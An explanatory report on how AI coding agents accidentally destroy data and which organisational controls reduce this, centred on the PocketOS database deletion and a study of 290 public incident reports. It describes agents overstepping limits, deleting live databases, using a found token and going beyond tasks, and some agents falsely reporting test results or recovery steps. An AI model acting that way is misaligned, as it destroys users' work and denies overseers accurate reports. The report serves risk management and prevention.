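# Organisational Measures for Reducing Accidental Harm from AI Agents

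## How AI agents cause harm by accident

An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. People use agents to write and test software, run servers, analyse data and organise files. Some agents have destroyed the files and databases they were assigned to work on, usually without anyone intending it. Organisations and lawmakers can try to prevent such accidents through risk assessment, limits on access, human approval, staff training, legal duties, liability and incident reporting. Most of these measures are older than AI agents, and how well they work for agents depends on how the accidents happen.

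### Agents, harnesses and the organisations behind them

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a database connection. The model requests a tool by writing a structured instruction, called a tool call. A separate program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these rounds. Coding agents commonly work on the user's own computer with the user's privileges, so they can normally open or delete any file that the user can.

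The harness also provides much of the protection. It can show a permission prompt before a risky call, which is a request for a person to approve that one action before the agent takes it. Users can switch these prompts off, which programmers call "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its professional work. These roles are harder to tell apart in practice because products contain other products. Anysphere makes the coding agent Cursor, but the model inside it may come from Anthropic, and the servers on which it acts may belong to a third party. A production system is the live system that customers or staff depend on. Developers normally try out changes first on a test copy, often called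 staging.

Accidental harm is damage that neither the user, the provider nor an attacker intended. It differs from misuse, where the user wants the damage, and from an attack, where an outsider causes it deliberately, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). A wiped folder looks the same in all three cases. The distinction matters for choosing a defence, because a measure against accidents need not withstand someone who is looking for its weaknesses. This advantage is smaller with agents than with careless people, because an agent that meets a barrier on one route to its goal may try another, as some of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues describe.

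### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the next day. The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by the engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events and differ mainly on what Railway's product already offered.

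The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. An employee might have asked a colleague for help, but the agent set about deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers, apparently to clear the fault.

To do that, it needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. An API (application programming interface) lets programs send instructions to a service, and a token proves that the sender has permission to use it. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed far more, including the deletion of storage volumes. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew this.

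The agent then sent a single deletion request to Railway's API. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds with no confirmation step.

The deletion also destroyed PocketOS's backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* states that wiping a volume deletes all backups of it. The most recent other usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while PocketOS ran on the old copy.

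Railway was eventually able to recover the rest, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He adds that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. The post does not make clear which set the engineers used.

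When asked afterwards why it had done all this, the agent produced a long apology that listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as testimony, but it is weak evidence. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it, and an angry question is likely to produce an apology. A log of tool calls would be stronger evidence. The rule quoted in the apology is still useful, because Crane confirms that its wording fits Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. It forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, but the agent deleted the volume without using Git, which is a tool for tracking versions of code. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, although any human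 reader would have understood its intent.

### Conflicting reports of the date and the loss

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, although two press reports imply that it was Saturday 25 April. Crane wrote in his post on the Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he gave 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, also give 24 April. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on Monday, "two days after the incident". *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), from ABC News, dates the confirmation to Sunday, the day after the deletion.

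The date of the recovery is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated Monday 27 April. The two reports would agree if Crane sent it late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe. Either way, PocketOS waited two to three days for its data.

The sources conflict more over how much data came back. On 4 May, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described PocketOS as recovering from the three-month-old copy with significant gaps, although the same article included a statement from Railway that it had restored the data. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of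 mostly wealthy countries, lists "significant data loss". Both descriptions were accurate on the Saturday, but Abdelwahab later wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Crane publicly confirmed the recovery. No outsider has published a check of the restored records, so the claim that all the data came back depends on Railway's account. The permanent loss that the early reports describe did not happen, but PocketOS and the rental firms still lost the weekend.

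Crane tagged Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane gives the same figure. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay in restoring them occurred because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the ticket. If so, this ordinary mix-up accounts for more of the outage than the technical repair does.

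Other customers should not count on the same help. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user called docrocket-mad asked for help after an accidental deletion in a production database. A reply said Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups. The customer cited the PocketOS case and asked for the engineers.

### Who decided what

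Reporters misidentified even the company behind Cursor, which is Anysphere. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates it. The confusion is understandable, because the accident would not have happened without choices made by four companies.

PocketOS, the deployer, created the token, left it on a disk the agent could read, and put the agent to work there. It also relied on backups inside the hosting company's system and had no recent copy elsewhere. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, which an accident investigator would want to know early.

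On the supplier's side, Anysphere decided which actions Cursor blocks and when it asks for permission. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands which might destroy production environments. Anthropic trained the model that responded to a login problem with a deletion. Crane stresses that this was the best model on sale, but Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's flagship by mid-April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it followed up the story, so the suppliers' account is missing.

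Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its web dashboard 48 hours to change their mind, but it applied no such delay when a program sent the same instruction through the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API, as announced in *Undoable deletes* (1 May 2026). It also now delays the deletion of backups.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or a single environment, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Abdelwahab has the stronger case on environments. Crane has the stronger case on operations, because Railway's description of project tokens does not separate permission to edit a domain from permission to delete a database. A token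 confined to the production environment might therefore have allowed the same accident. A token confined to staging would have prevented it, but could not have been used to manage live domains.

Some users of X blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both are describing the fact that an agent running with its user's privileges can reach every key on the user's disk, whether or not anybody thought of that as giving it access. Crane's reply would make sense if the agent had been a contractor, who would have some idea of which files not to open.

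### A study of 290 public reports

A single case cannot show which of these failures are common. Zhong and colleagues (University of Wisconsin-Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports (205) come from bug trackers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The team excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

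The researchers first read and labelled 100 of the 290 reports by hand, working out definitions for the kinds of damage and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, so its labels for the first 100 could be compared with the human ones. The researchers reviewed the agent's output and refined the definitions as they went. They do not report how often the agent and the humans agreed, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

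The reports comprise 158 incidents, in which somebody suffered confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a working attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated damage. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits together. Nearly a quarter of those 207 are demonstrations of attacks, so the impact figures do not measure accidents alone.

Overwriting was the most common type of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files or replaced real data with invented data. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys made up 17%. Leaks probably account for a smaller share of pure accidents, since stealing a secret is a natural thing for a security researcher to demonstrate. In 42% of reports, the harm extended beyond the agent's assigned project folder to system files, personal files or stored secrets.

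In the reports that show how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. The researchers call this lying, but a false statement does not show that the model intended to deceive. Among users whose awareness is known, 83% noticed the damage at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed (figures are rounded). The unnoticed cases typically involved silent theft of credentials and became public through security researchers.

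Where the reports show whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were permanent (23% total and 17% partial). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to undo, often because the project kept earlier versions of its files. The share of total, permanent losses is alarming for tools that people use on their own documents.

To identify causes, Zhong and colleagues re-examined all 290 reports for what the model, the harness and the user's review had each contributed. One report can count under several causes.

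| Where the cause lay | Reports (of 290) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); obeyed instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failed (147); access rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80); prompt too uninformative to judge (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, about 1.7 per report, so more than one thing went wrong in a typical accident. The same seems true of the PocketOS case.

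In 76 reports of model error, the agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files that a user had asked it to rename. In 50, it understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 27 more, the agent used a tool incorrectly, including one case where a badly punctuated command wiped a whole drive. Instructions helped less than users expected. In 38 reports, the model did not follow a relevant instruction that was in its working text. In 28, the harness had removed the instruction when it condensed a long session to make room. A better model might fix the first problem, but it could not follow an instruction that the harness had removed.

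The harness figures cover the protections that developers built to stop accidents. Some protections blocked one route to a file but left another open. Others allowed or blocked commands based on their wording, which is an unreliable guide to their effects. Sandboxes, which confine an agent to part of the computer, tended to block legitimate work while leaving the files inside the boundary exposed. Fixed access rules had a similar problem, because nobody can predict exactly which files a task will need. When the rules were too strict, people turned them off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

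When human review failed, it was mostly because no review took place. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, a problem known as approval fatigue. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command, but even an attentive reader could not have told from it what would happen to the files.

The table would be misleading as a ranking of blame. It includes the 83 weaknesses, which harmed nobody, and it draws on a bug tracker, where people report a product's defects. Both raise the count for the harness. Users who approved something foolish have less reason to report it, which lowers the count for user review.

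### What public reports leave out

Nobody can work out from these reports how often agents cause accidents, because the study has no count of the tasks that agents carried out. Coding agents have millions of users, so a couple of hundred incidents and exploits in two years could mean that accidents are extremely rare, or that hardly anyone reports them. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor do not show that Cursor is safer. The difference may come from the number of users, or from where each company invites complaints.

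Laboratory tests can show something about what happens when an agent meets a hazard, but not how often it meets one in everyday work. Zhong and colleagues set 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, and Claude Code, without extra protection, let the damage happen in 10 of them. The researchers built these tasks as traps, so the rate is not an estimate of how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

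Many accidents never become public. A company that restores its files from last night's copy has little reason to tell anyone, and a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, leaves even less evidence. Some reports appear only in obscure places. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, a customer writing as johanstivenrengifo said that an AI agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty one. The thread closed as "solved" with no replies. This is one person's unverified account, but a collection of well-known cases will miss events of this kind.

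The study is also limited to damage to files by agents on people's own machines. It would have excluded the PocketOS deletion even without the March cut-off, because the agent made the deletion through a hosting company's API. Agents that send emails, move money or change customer accounts can cause kinds of harm that do not appear in the collection.

Accidents have continued since the study ended. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Accidents also happen to people who are not programmers. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Press reports cannot show whether such accidents are becoming more or less frequent per task, because use of agents has also been growing.

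### Where an organisation can intervene

Before deployment, an organisation can ask what the agent will be able to access and how much damage its worst mistake there would do. At PocketOS, this would have meant finding a forgotten token in an unrelated file. A search of the disk might find such a token, which people are unlikely to remember in a meeting.

The organisation can also limit what the agent can reach, by keeping production keys off the machine or giving the agent keys with narrower permissions. These limits are useful because they do not depend on the model's judgement. Crane likewise argues that instructions to a model are only advisory and that limits should be enforced in the systems the agent acts on.

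While the agent acts, a person or a program can check a proposed step and refuse it. The check has to come before the step because nobody can notice and stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and in most of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent itself raised no alarm.

Recovery from harm depends on backups that the same mistake cannot destroy, deletions that stay reversible for a while, and knowing whom to call. A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an education site founded by Alexey Grigorev, in an accident that became public in March 2026. Amazon's cloud service recovered the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a faster tier of support. According to Chandler, Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and deletion protection in the cloud settings, but changed nothing about the agent.

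## Risk assessment before an agent is put to work

Grigorev added backups and deletion protection after an agent had destroyed the database. Risk assessment is meant to find such gaps beforehand. The people responsible for an agent write down what it could damage, how likely and how serious the damage would be, and what they will do about it. Somebody then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Organisations did this for machinery and ordinary software long before AI agents existed, and EU law will make it compulsory for some AI systems. Agents are harder to assess because nobody can list everything that an agent might do.

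### From a list of agents to a signed decision

An organisation cannot assess an agent it does not know about, so risk assessment starts with a list of the agents in use. The list should include agents that staff installed themselves and agents that arrived inside other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a central system that issues every agent's identity and permissions and links each agent to someone accountable. Without such a system, the number of agents grows and nobody knows which are still needed.

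The assessor then describes what each agent can do and access. An agent may have access its owner didn't intend, as with the PocketOS token, so it is safer to log in with the agent's own account, search for keys and see which systems they open. IMDA likewise advises deployers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to test its restrictions before launch by attempting forbidden actions.

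Once the team has that description, it can name the events it wants to avoid. "The agent deletes the live customer database" is specific enough for the team to identify causes, consequences and possible controls, whereas "the agent makes a mistake" is too vague. The kinds of damage that Zhong and colleagues catalogued would make a reasonable starting list. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies, recommends involving lawyers, security staff, engineers and end users, and recording scenarios however unlikely they seem.

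Each event needs an estimate of severity and of likelihood. Severity is easier to estimate because much of it depends on checkable facts, such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Likelihood depends on how the agent will behave. Public reports of accidents do not provide a rate, and the UK government acknowledges that AI projects lack the historical data to estimate likelihood. The government suggests combining service records, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials in a safe environment.

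The team then chooses what to do about each risk. It can drop the use, add controls, pass some of the risk to another party such as a supplier, or accept the risk. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, combined these options when it used an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to production systems and security settings.

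The Dayos scheme is sensible, but its decision to put password resets and access requests in the lowest tier is open to question. The company considers these actions fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but cannot reverse the disclosure of anything that person has already read. Assessors who score reversibility should therefore consider an action's consequences as well as the setting it changed.

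The assessment should record the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls are applied, and name the person who accepts it. At the accounting and consulting firm PwC in Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, the business owner of a report-drafting agent is accountable for its responsible use, while a separate risk team advises on controls. The UK government wants a department's board to approve in advance how much AI risk the department will take, so that teams do not each set their own limit. Naming one person is harder when several teams build parts of the same agent.

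An assessment describes the agent at one point in time, so the record should also state what will trigger a new assessment. IMDA lists as triggers a model update, a modified tool, a change in the business or the law, and odd behaviour by the agent. It suggests a light review for a reworded prompt and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. A new permission should also trigger a review, but it is easy to miss because creating a token for some other purpose, as PocketOS did, does not look like a change to a coding agent.

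### Two frameworks from Singapore

IMDA's framework is voluntary guidance. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026, was updated in June, and reflects comments from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations first consider whether an agent should do the job at all, since a fixed program serves some tasks better. They then assess how severe any harm could be, based on factors such as how much error the work can tolerate, the agent's access to sensitive data, and whether its actions are reversible. They also assess how likely harm is, based on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, and how much the deployer can see of an agent that somebody else runs. IMDA gives no formula for combining these factors.

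Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, start risk assessment from the agent's capabilities. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. A capability is something the agent can do by itself, such as run code, search the internet, make payments or manage files. The team analyses capabilities rather than tools because tools are numerous and change quickly, and one tool can allow many different actions. People without technical training can also understand a capability such as making payments.

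A developer using this framework lists the agent's capabilities and looks them up in a register of known risks. The register also covers risks from the agent's parts, such as its model and memory, and from the design of the system around it. Each entry describes a type of failure, the resulting harm and the recommended controls. The developer scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, sets aside those below the organisation's chosen threshold, and applies controls to the rest.

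Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and require 17 controls. An agent that builds web applications for people who cannot program has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. The difference is partly due to the agents' abilities and partly due to the second invented company being more cautious and setting a lower threshold for likelihood.

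The threshold can exclude ruinous but unlikely events, because a risk must reach the minimum on both scales. The research assistant's owners, who require 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, would set aside any event with a likelihood of 2, even a ruinous one. Accidents like the one at PocketOS may well be of this kind. An organisation could fix this by keeping on the list every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

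The second example also shows how a score can depend on an assumption. Khoo and colleagues give the deletion of database tables or files an impact of 3 out of 5 because the application is deployed only to a staging environment. The PocketOS agent was also working in staging. The score is right only if the agent cannot reach production from staging, which the assessor would have to test.

IMDA's framework is more helpful for deciding whether to use an agent and who should be responsible for it, while GovTech's capability framework is better for finding specific risks and matching them with controls. IMDA adapted its description of an agent's components partly from GovTech's framework, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

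### Bow-tie analysis

Bow-tie analysis examines one risk from the register in detail. The analyst writes the unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls meant to prevent the event go between it and its causes, and controls meant to limit the harm go between it and its consequences. The lines connecting the event to its causes and consequences spread out on both sides like a bow tie, which gives the diagram its name.

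The following example uses the event "the agent deletes the live customer database" at an invented company.

| Side of the diagram | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Agent mistakes the live system for the test copy | Separate credentials for each |
| Left | Agent finds a forgotten key with broad powers | Regular search for stray keys |
| Left | User asks the agent to "clean up" without saying what | None |
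| Right | Company loses its records permanently | Backups with another hosting company |
| Right | Staff cannot see today's bookings | Daily offline copy of the bookings |

The gap in the third row is hard to overlook in the diagram. Using the diagram, the team also has to plan for the hours after the deletion, which are easy to leave out when discussing prevention.

The diagram can also make a system look safer than it is. It shows each control separately, so two controls look independent even when a single fault would disable both. At PocketOS, one token could delete both the database and its backups. The analyst therefore has to identify what would disable each control and look for faults that would disable more than one. The diagram also draws causes as separate lines, which do not show how one cause can make another worse.

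### An expected loss, with invented figures

Estimating the likelihood and cost of an accident can help a company decide which controls to pay for. In an example with invented figures, a company runs an agent 4,800 times a year. The agent makes a destructive error in 1 run out of 5,000, and each error costs $250,000. The company should expect an average of 4,800 ÷ 5,000 = 0.96 errors a year, and an average yearly loss of 0.96 × $250,000 = $240,000.

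Separate credentials for the live system stop 95% of these errors, which cuts the expected loss to $12,000. Backups cut the remaining loss by 80%, to $2,400, which is 1% of the original loss.

The error rate is the least certain of these numbers, so the company should check how the assessment changes if the true rate is ten times higher or lower.

| Error rate | No controls | Separate credentials | Credentials and backups |
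|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $24,000 | $1,200 | $240 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $240,000 | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| 1 in 500 | $2,400,000 | $120,000 | $24,000 |

The credentials are worth buying in every row unless they are expensive. The case for the backups is less clear. Once the credentials are in place, the backups save only $9,600 a year at the original rate, so a company that trusted the estimate might refuse to pay $15,000 for them. If the true rate is 1 in 500, they save $96,000. The value of each control also depends on which one the analyst counts first, because backups without the credentials would save $192,000 a year.

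The $2,400 figure is also correct only if the backups work as well for errors that get past the credentials as for any other error. They may not, because an agent that gets past separate credentials has probably found a powerful key, which may also let it delete backups. If every such error destroys the backups, the expected loss stays at $12,000. A single flaw that disables both controls in 10% of errors would be worse. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × $240,000 (the loss with neither control) + 0.9 × $2,400, or about $26,000, which is 11 times the original estimate. Finding out whether the controls share a weakness could therefore matter as much as a better estimate of the error rate.

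Scoring risks from 1 to 5 can hide these problems. In the UK government's scheme, the team multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score. A likelihood below 5% scores 1 and one between 50% and 80% scores 4, but the table of likelihoods does not specify a period. In the invented example, the chance of a destructive error is 0.02% per run but about 62% per year. If the loss were £250,000, its impact would score 4, so the risk would score 4 out of 25 when assessed per run and 16 when assessed per year. An assessor using such a scale should state the period.

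A trial can improve the estimate, though slowly. Even at a rate of 1 error in 5,000 runs, the company has a 38% chance of an error-free first year, so such a year is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The company would need about 15,000 error-free runs, more than three years of work, to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 5,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 with the same confidence takes only about 1,500 error-free runs, or less than four months. The company can count errors without exposing its data, because the logs will show deletion attempts that the credentials blocked. These estimates assume that the work and the model stay the same, which is another reason to reassess when the model changes.

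### Interviews with 35 developers at IBM

People who build agents often lack such numbers and have other demands on their time. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All had built agents for users and had tried to deal with the risks. Each developer filled in a questionnaire, ranked five risks relevant to their own product, and drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The researchers then counted how many developers raised each theme.

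Nineteen developers worried about inaccuracy, the most common concern, often because an early error can grow over many steps. Sixteen were concerned about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about agents leaking confidential information. Eight feared that an agent would break the rules in its instructions. One developer had already seen the company's cybersecurity team flag an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a disk.

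Developers ranked risks to the product's success highest. Fourteen considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 considered whether people would use it, 12 considered failures in production, and 11 considered compliance with regulations. This ranking covers many accidents, since customers will complain if, for example, they lose a database. The ranking gives less weight to harm to non-customers, and Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention to effects such as job losses.

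The most common obstacle, raised in 22 interviews, was the engineering work needed to build and maintain each control. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks in parts that other teams had built or that they considered outside their job. Twelve said that controls made the agent perform worse, and nine mentioned time pressure. These counts cover only what came up in conversation, so the 26 developers who didn't mention time pressure may have faced it too. Limited ownership seems the easiest of these problems to fix with a risk assessment, which can at least assign each risk to a named person.

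Many developers also could not tell whether their controls worked. Ten lacked ways to assess the risks. One developer of a legal agent said there was "almost no way" to mark an answer as correct or incorrect, and another developer could not get enough realistic examples from a client. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because another language model did the checking. These developers would have struggled to produce a figure like the invented company's 95% for its credentials when one model checks another.

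Fifteen developers reduced the risk by limiting their agent's ability to adapt, for example with fixed responses, and one had turned the product into a "predefined workflow". Lee and colleagues present this as a tension, because the controls remove what makes agents useful. It can also be a good result, since a company that only needs a fixed workflow can avoid the extra risk of an agent.

The sample comes from one company, and people who had already worked on agent risks are probably more aware of them than most developers. IBM also had an AI ethics board and AI governance software, though the study did not examine how well these covered agents. A small firm with neither may find assessment even harder.

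### Paperwork or prevention

None of these works compares accident rates with and without a risk assessment. Lee and colleagues recorded what developers said and did not count accidents. Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the risks and controls in their register are the right ones. In its account of Dayos, IMDA reports how much the agent saves in licence fees ($121,000 a year) but not how often it made a mistake. A fair comparison would be difficult, because companies that assess their agents carefully are probably careful in other ways too. A large company could introduce assessments in some teams before others and compare accidents per run, much as hospitals have tested surgical checklists by counting complications.

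Critics can reasonably object that an assessment without such evidence is a formality. A busy team can copy last year's answers, pick scores that keep the project below the threshold, and get a signature that protects the manager more than the data. Khoo and colleagues recommend that developers in large organisations declare an agent's capabilities on a simple form. This procedure could be misused in the same way, although they also want a central team to check the forms. Honest answers can also be wrong. For example, PocketOS could have declared in good faith that its agent had no access to the live database.

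*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Conventional assessment requires a full list of the system's activities, and no such list exists for an agent with a broad job. Assessors therefore refuse to approve such agents, and many never get beyond the trial stage. The usual solution is to narrow the agent's job until it can be assessed, which rules out more ambitious uses. Refusal is sometimes the right decision for preventing accidents, but it could also lead impatient staff to run the agent without telling the assessor.

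An assessor can find out what an agent is able to destroy without predicting what it will do, which is the best reply to both objections. Nobody at PocketOS could have foreseen how the agent would respond to a login problem, but checking which keys it could reach would have shown the worst it could do.

Findings from a risk assessment matter only if somebody acts on them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for turning principles into enforceable technical and organisational mechanisms, and for assessing an agent's whole run as well as its final output. An agent can delete something while producing a correct report, and a check of the report alone would miss the deletion.

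A manager can judge an assessment by what changed because of it, such as a permission removed, a backup moved to another company, or a proposed use rejected. If nothing changed, either the agent was already well contained or the assessment was a waste of time. Trying to restore last night's backup would help the manager find out which.

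## Limits on access, control of changes and recovery

When a risk assessment finds a gap, the remedy is usually one of a handful of old rules from computer administration.

| Rule | Who does what | Error it stops or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The owner of each system gives the agent only the access its task needs | Actions outside the task |
| Own identity, short-lived credentials | Administrators give each agent its own account and keys that expire | Use of borrowed or forgotten keys |
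| Separate test and production systems | Engineers keep live data and live keys out of the agent's workspace | Mistaking the live system for a copy |
| Staged release | The release team sends a change to a few users first | Faults that appear soon after release |
| Second person's review | A colleague who knows the system approves the change | Errors a reader can see in the change |
| Power to stop the agent | A named person on duty can cut off its access | Errors that continue for minutes or hours |
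| Independent backups | Someone keeps copies under another account and tests them | Permanent loss |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility. The principles appear in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers lack incentives to use them. The accidents below mostly support the claim about existing methods.

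### Least privilege and separate identities

An agent that writes a weekly sales report has to read the sales records and save one document. Under least privilege, the database administrator creates an account for it that can only read those records. If the agent misunderstands its job and tries to delete them, the database rejects the command and any further attempts.

Many people run AI agents under their own accounts. In July 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on a Mac (Gil, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, 2026). An account that could write to only one folder would have confined the loss to that folder.

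Giving each agent a separate account also makes accidents easier to investigate and agents easier to shut out. When an agent uses an employee's account, the log records the agent's actions under the employee's name, and an administrator can't lock out the agent without locking out the employee as well.

Companies can make credentials, such as passwords and tokens, expire. For example, a service can issue a new token at the start of each task and cancel it an hour later. With such a service, the forgotten token at PocketOS would probably have stopped working before the agent found it. Setting up the service takes more work than pasting a permanent key into a file, which is why companies still leave permanent keys in files.

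These measures do little about mistakes within the task. An agent that has to edit customer records can edit them wrongly even if its access lasts only an hour. If the system allows it, the administrator can narrow the permission further, for example by permitting edits but not deletions.

### Separating test systems from live ones

Many accidents begin when an agent is supposed to be working on a copy of a live system. The usual protection is to separate the two, but people often rely on an instruction to do this.

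In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it had working access to the database. An administrator can enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to change the live system until the freeze ends.

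Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code. Both measures would protect users even if the model ignored instructions as badly as before.

The separation between test and live files can also be incomplete. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September 2026 was repairing software for analysing old stock-options data, which included rebuilding a test environment. It had explicit instructions to change only the test copy, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The test copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled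 Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the error to a clean-up script that the agent had written itself.

The agent may therefore have been following its instructions as far as it could tell. Repeating them in capital letters would not have helped. If its account had lacked permission to delete the live files, the script would have failed when it reached them. A test machine with no connection to the live files would have been safer still. The details should be treated with some caution, because TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* traces the story to one developer's now-deleted Reddit post. The mechanism is still plausible, and a script written carelessly by a person can fail in the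 same way.

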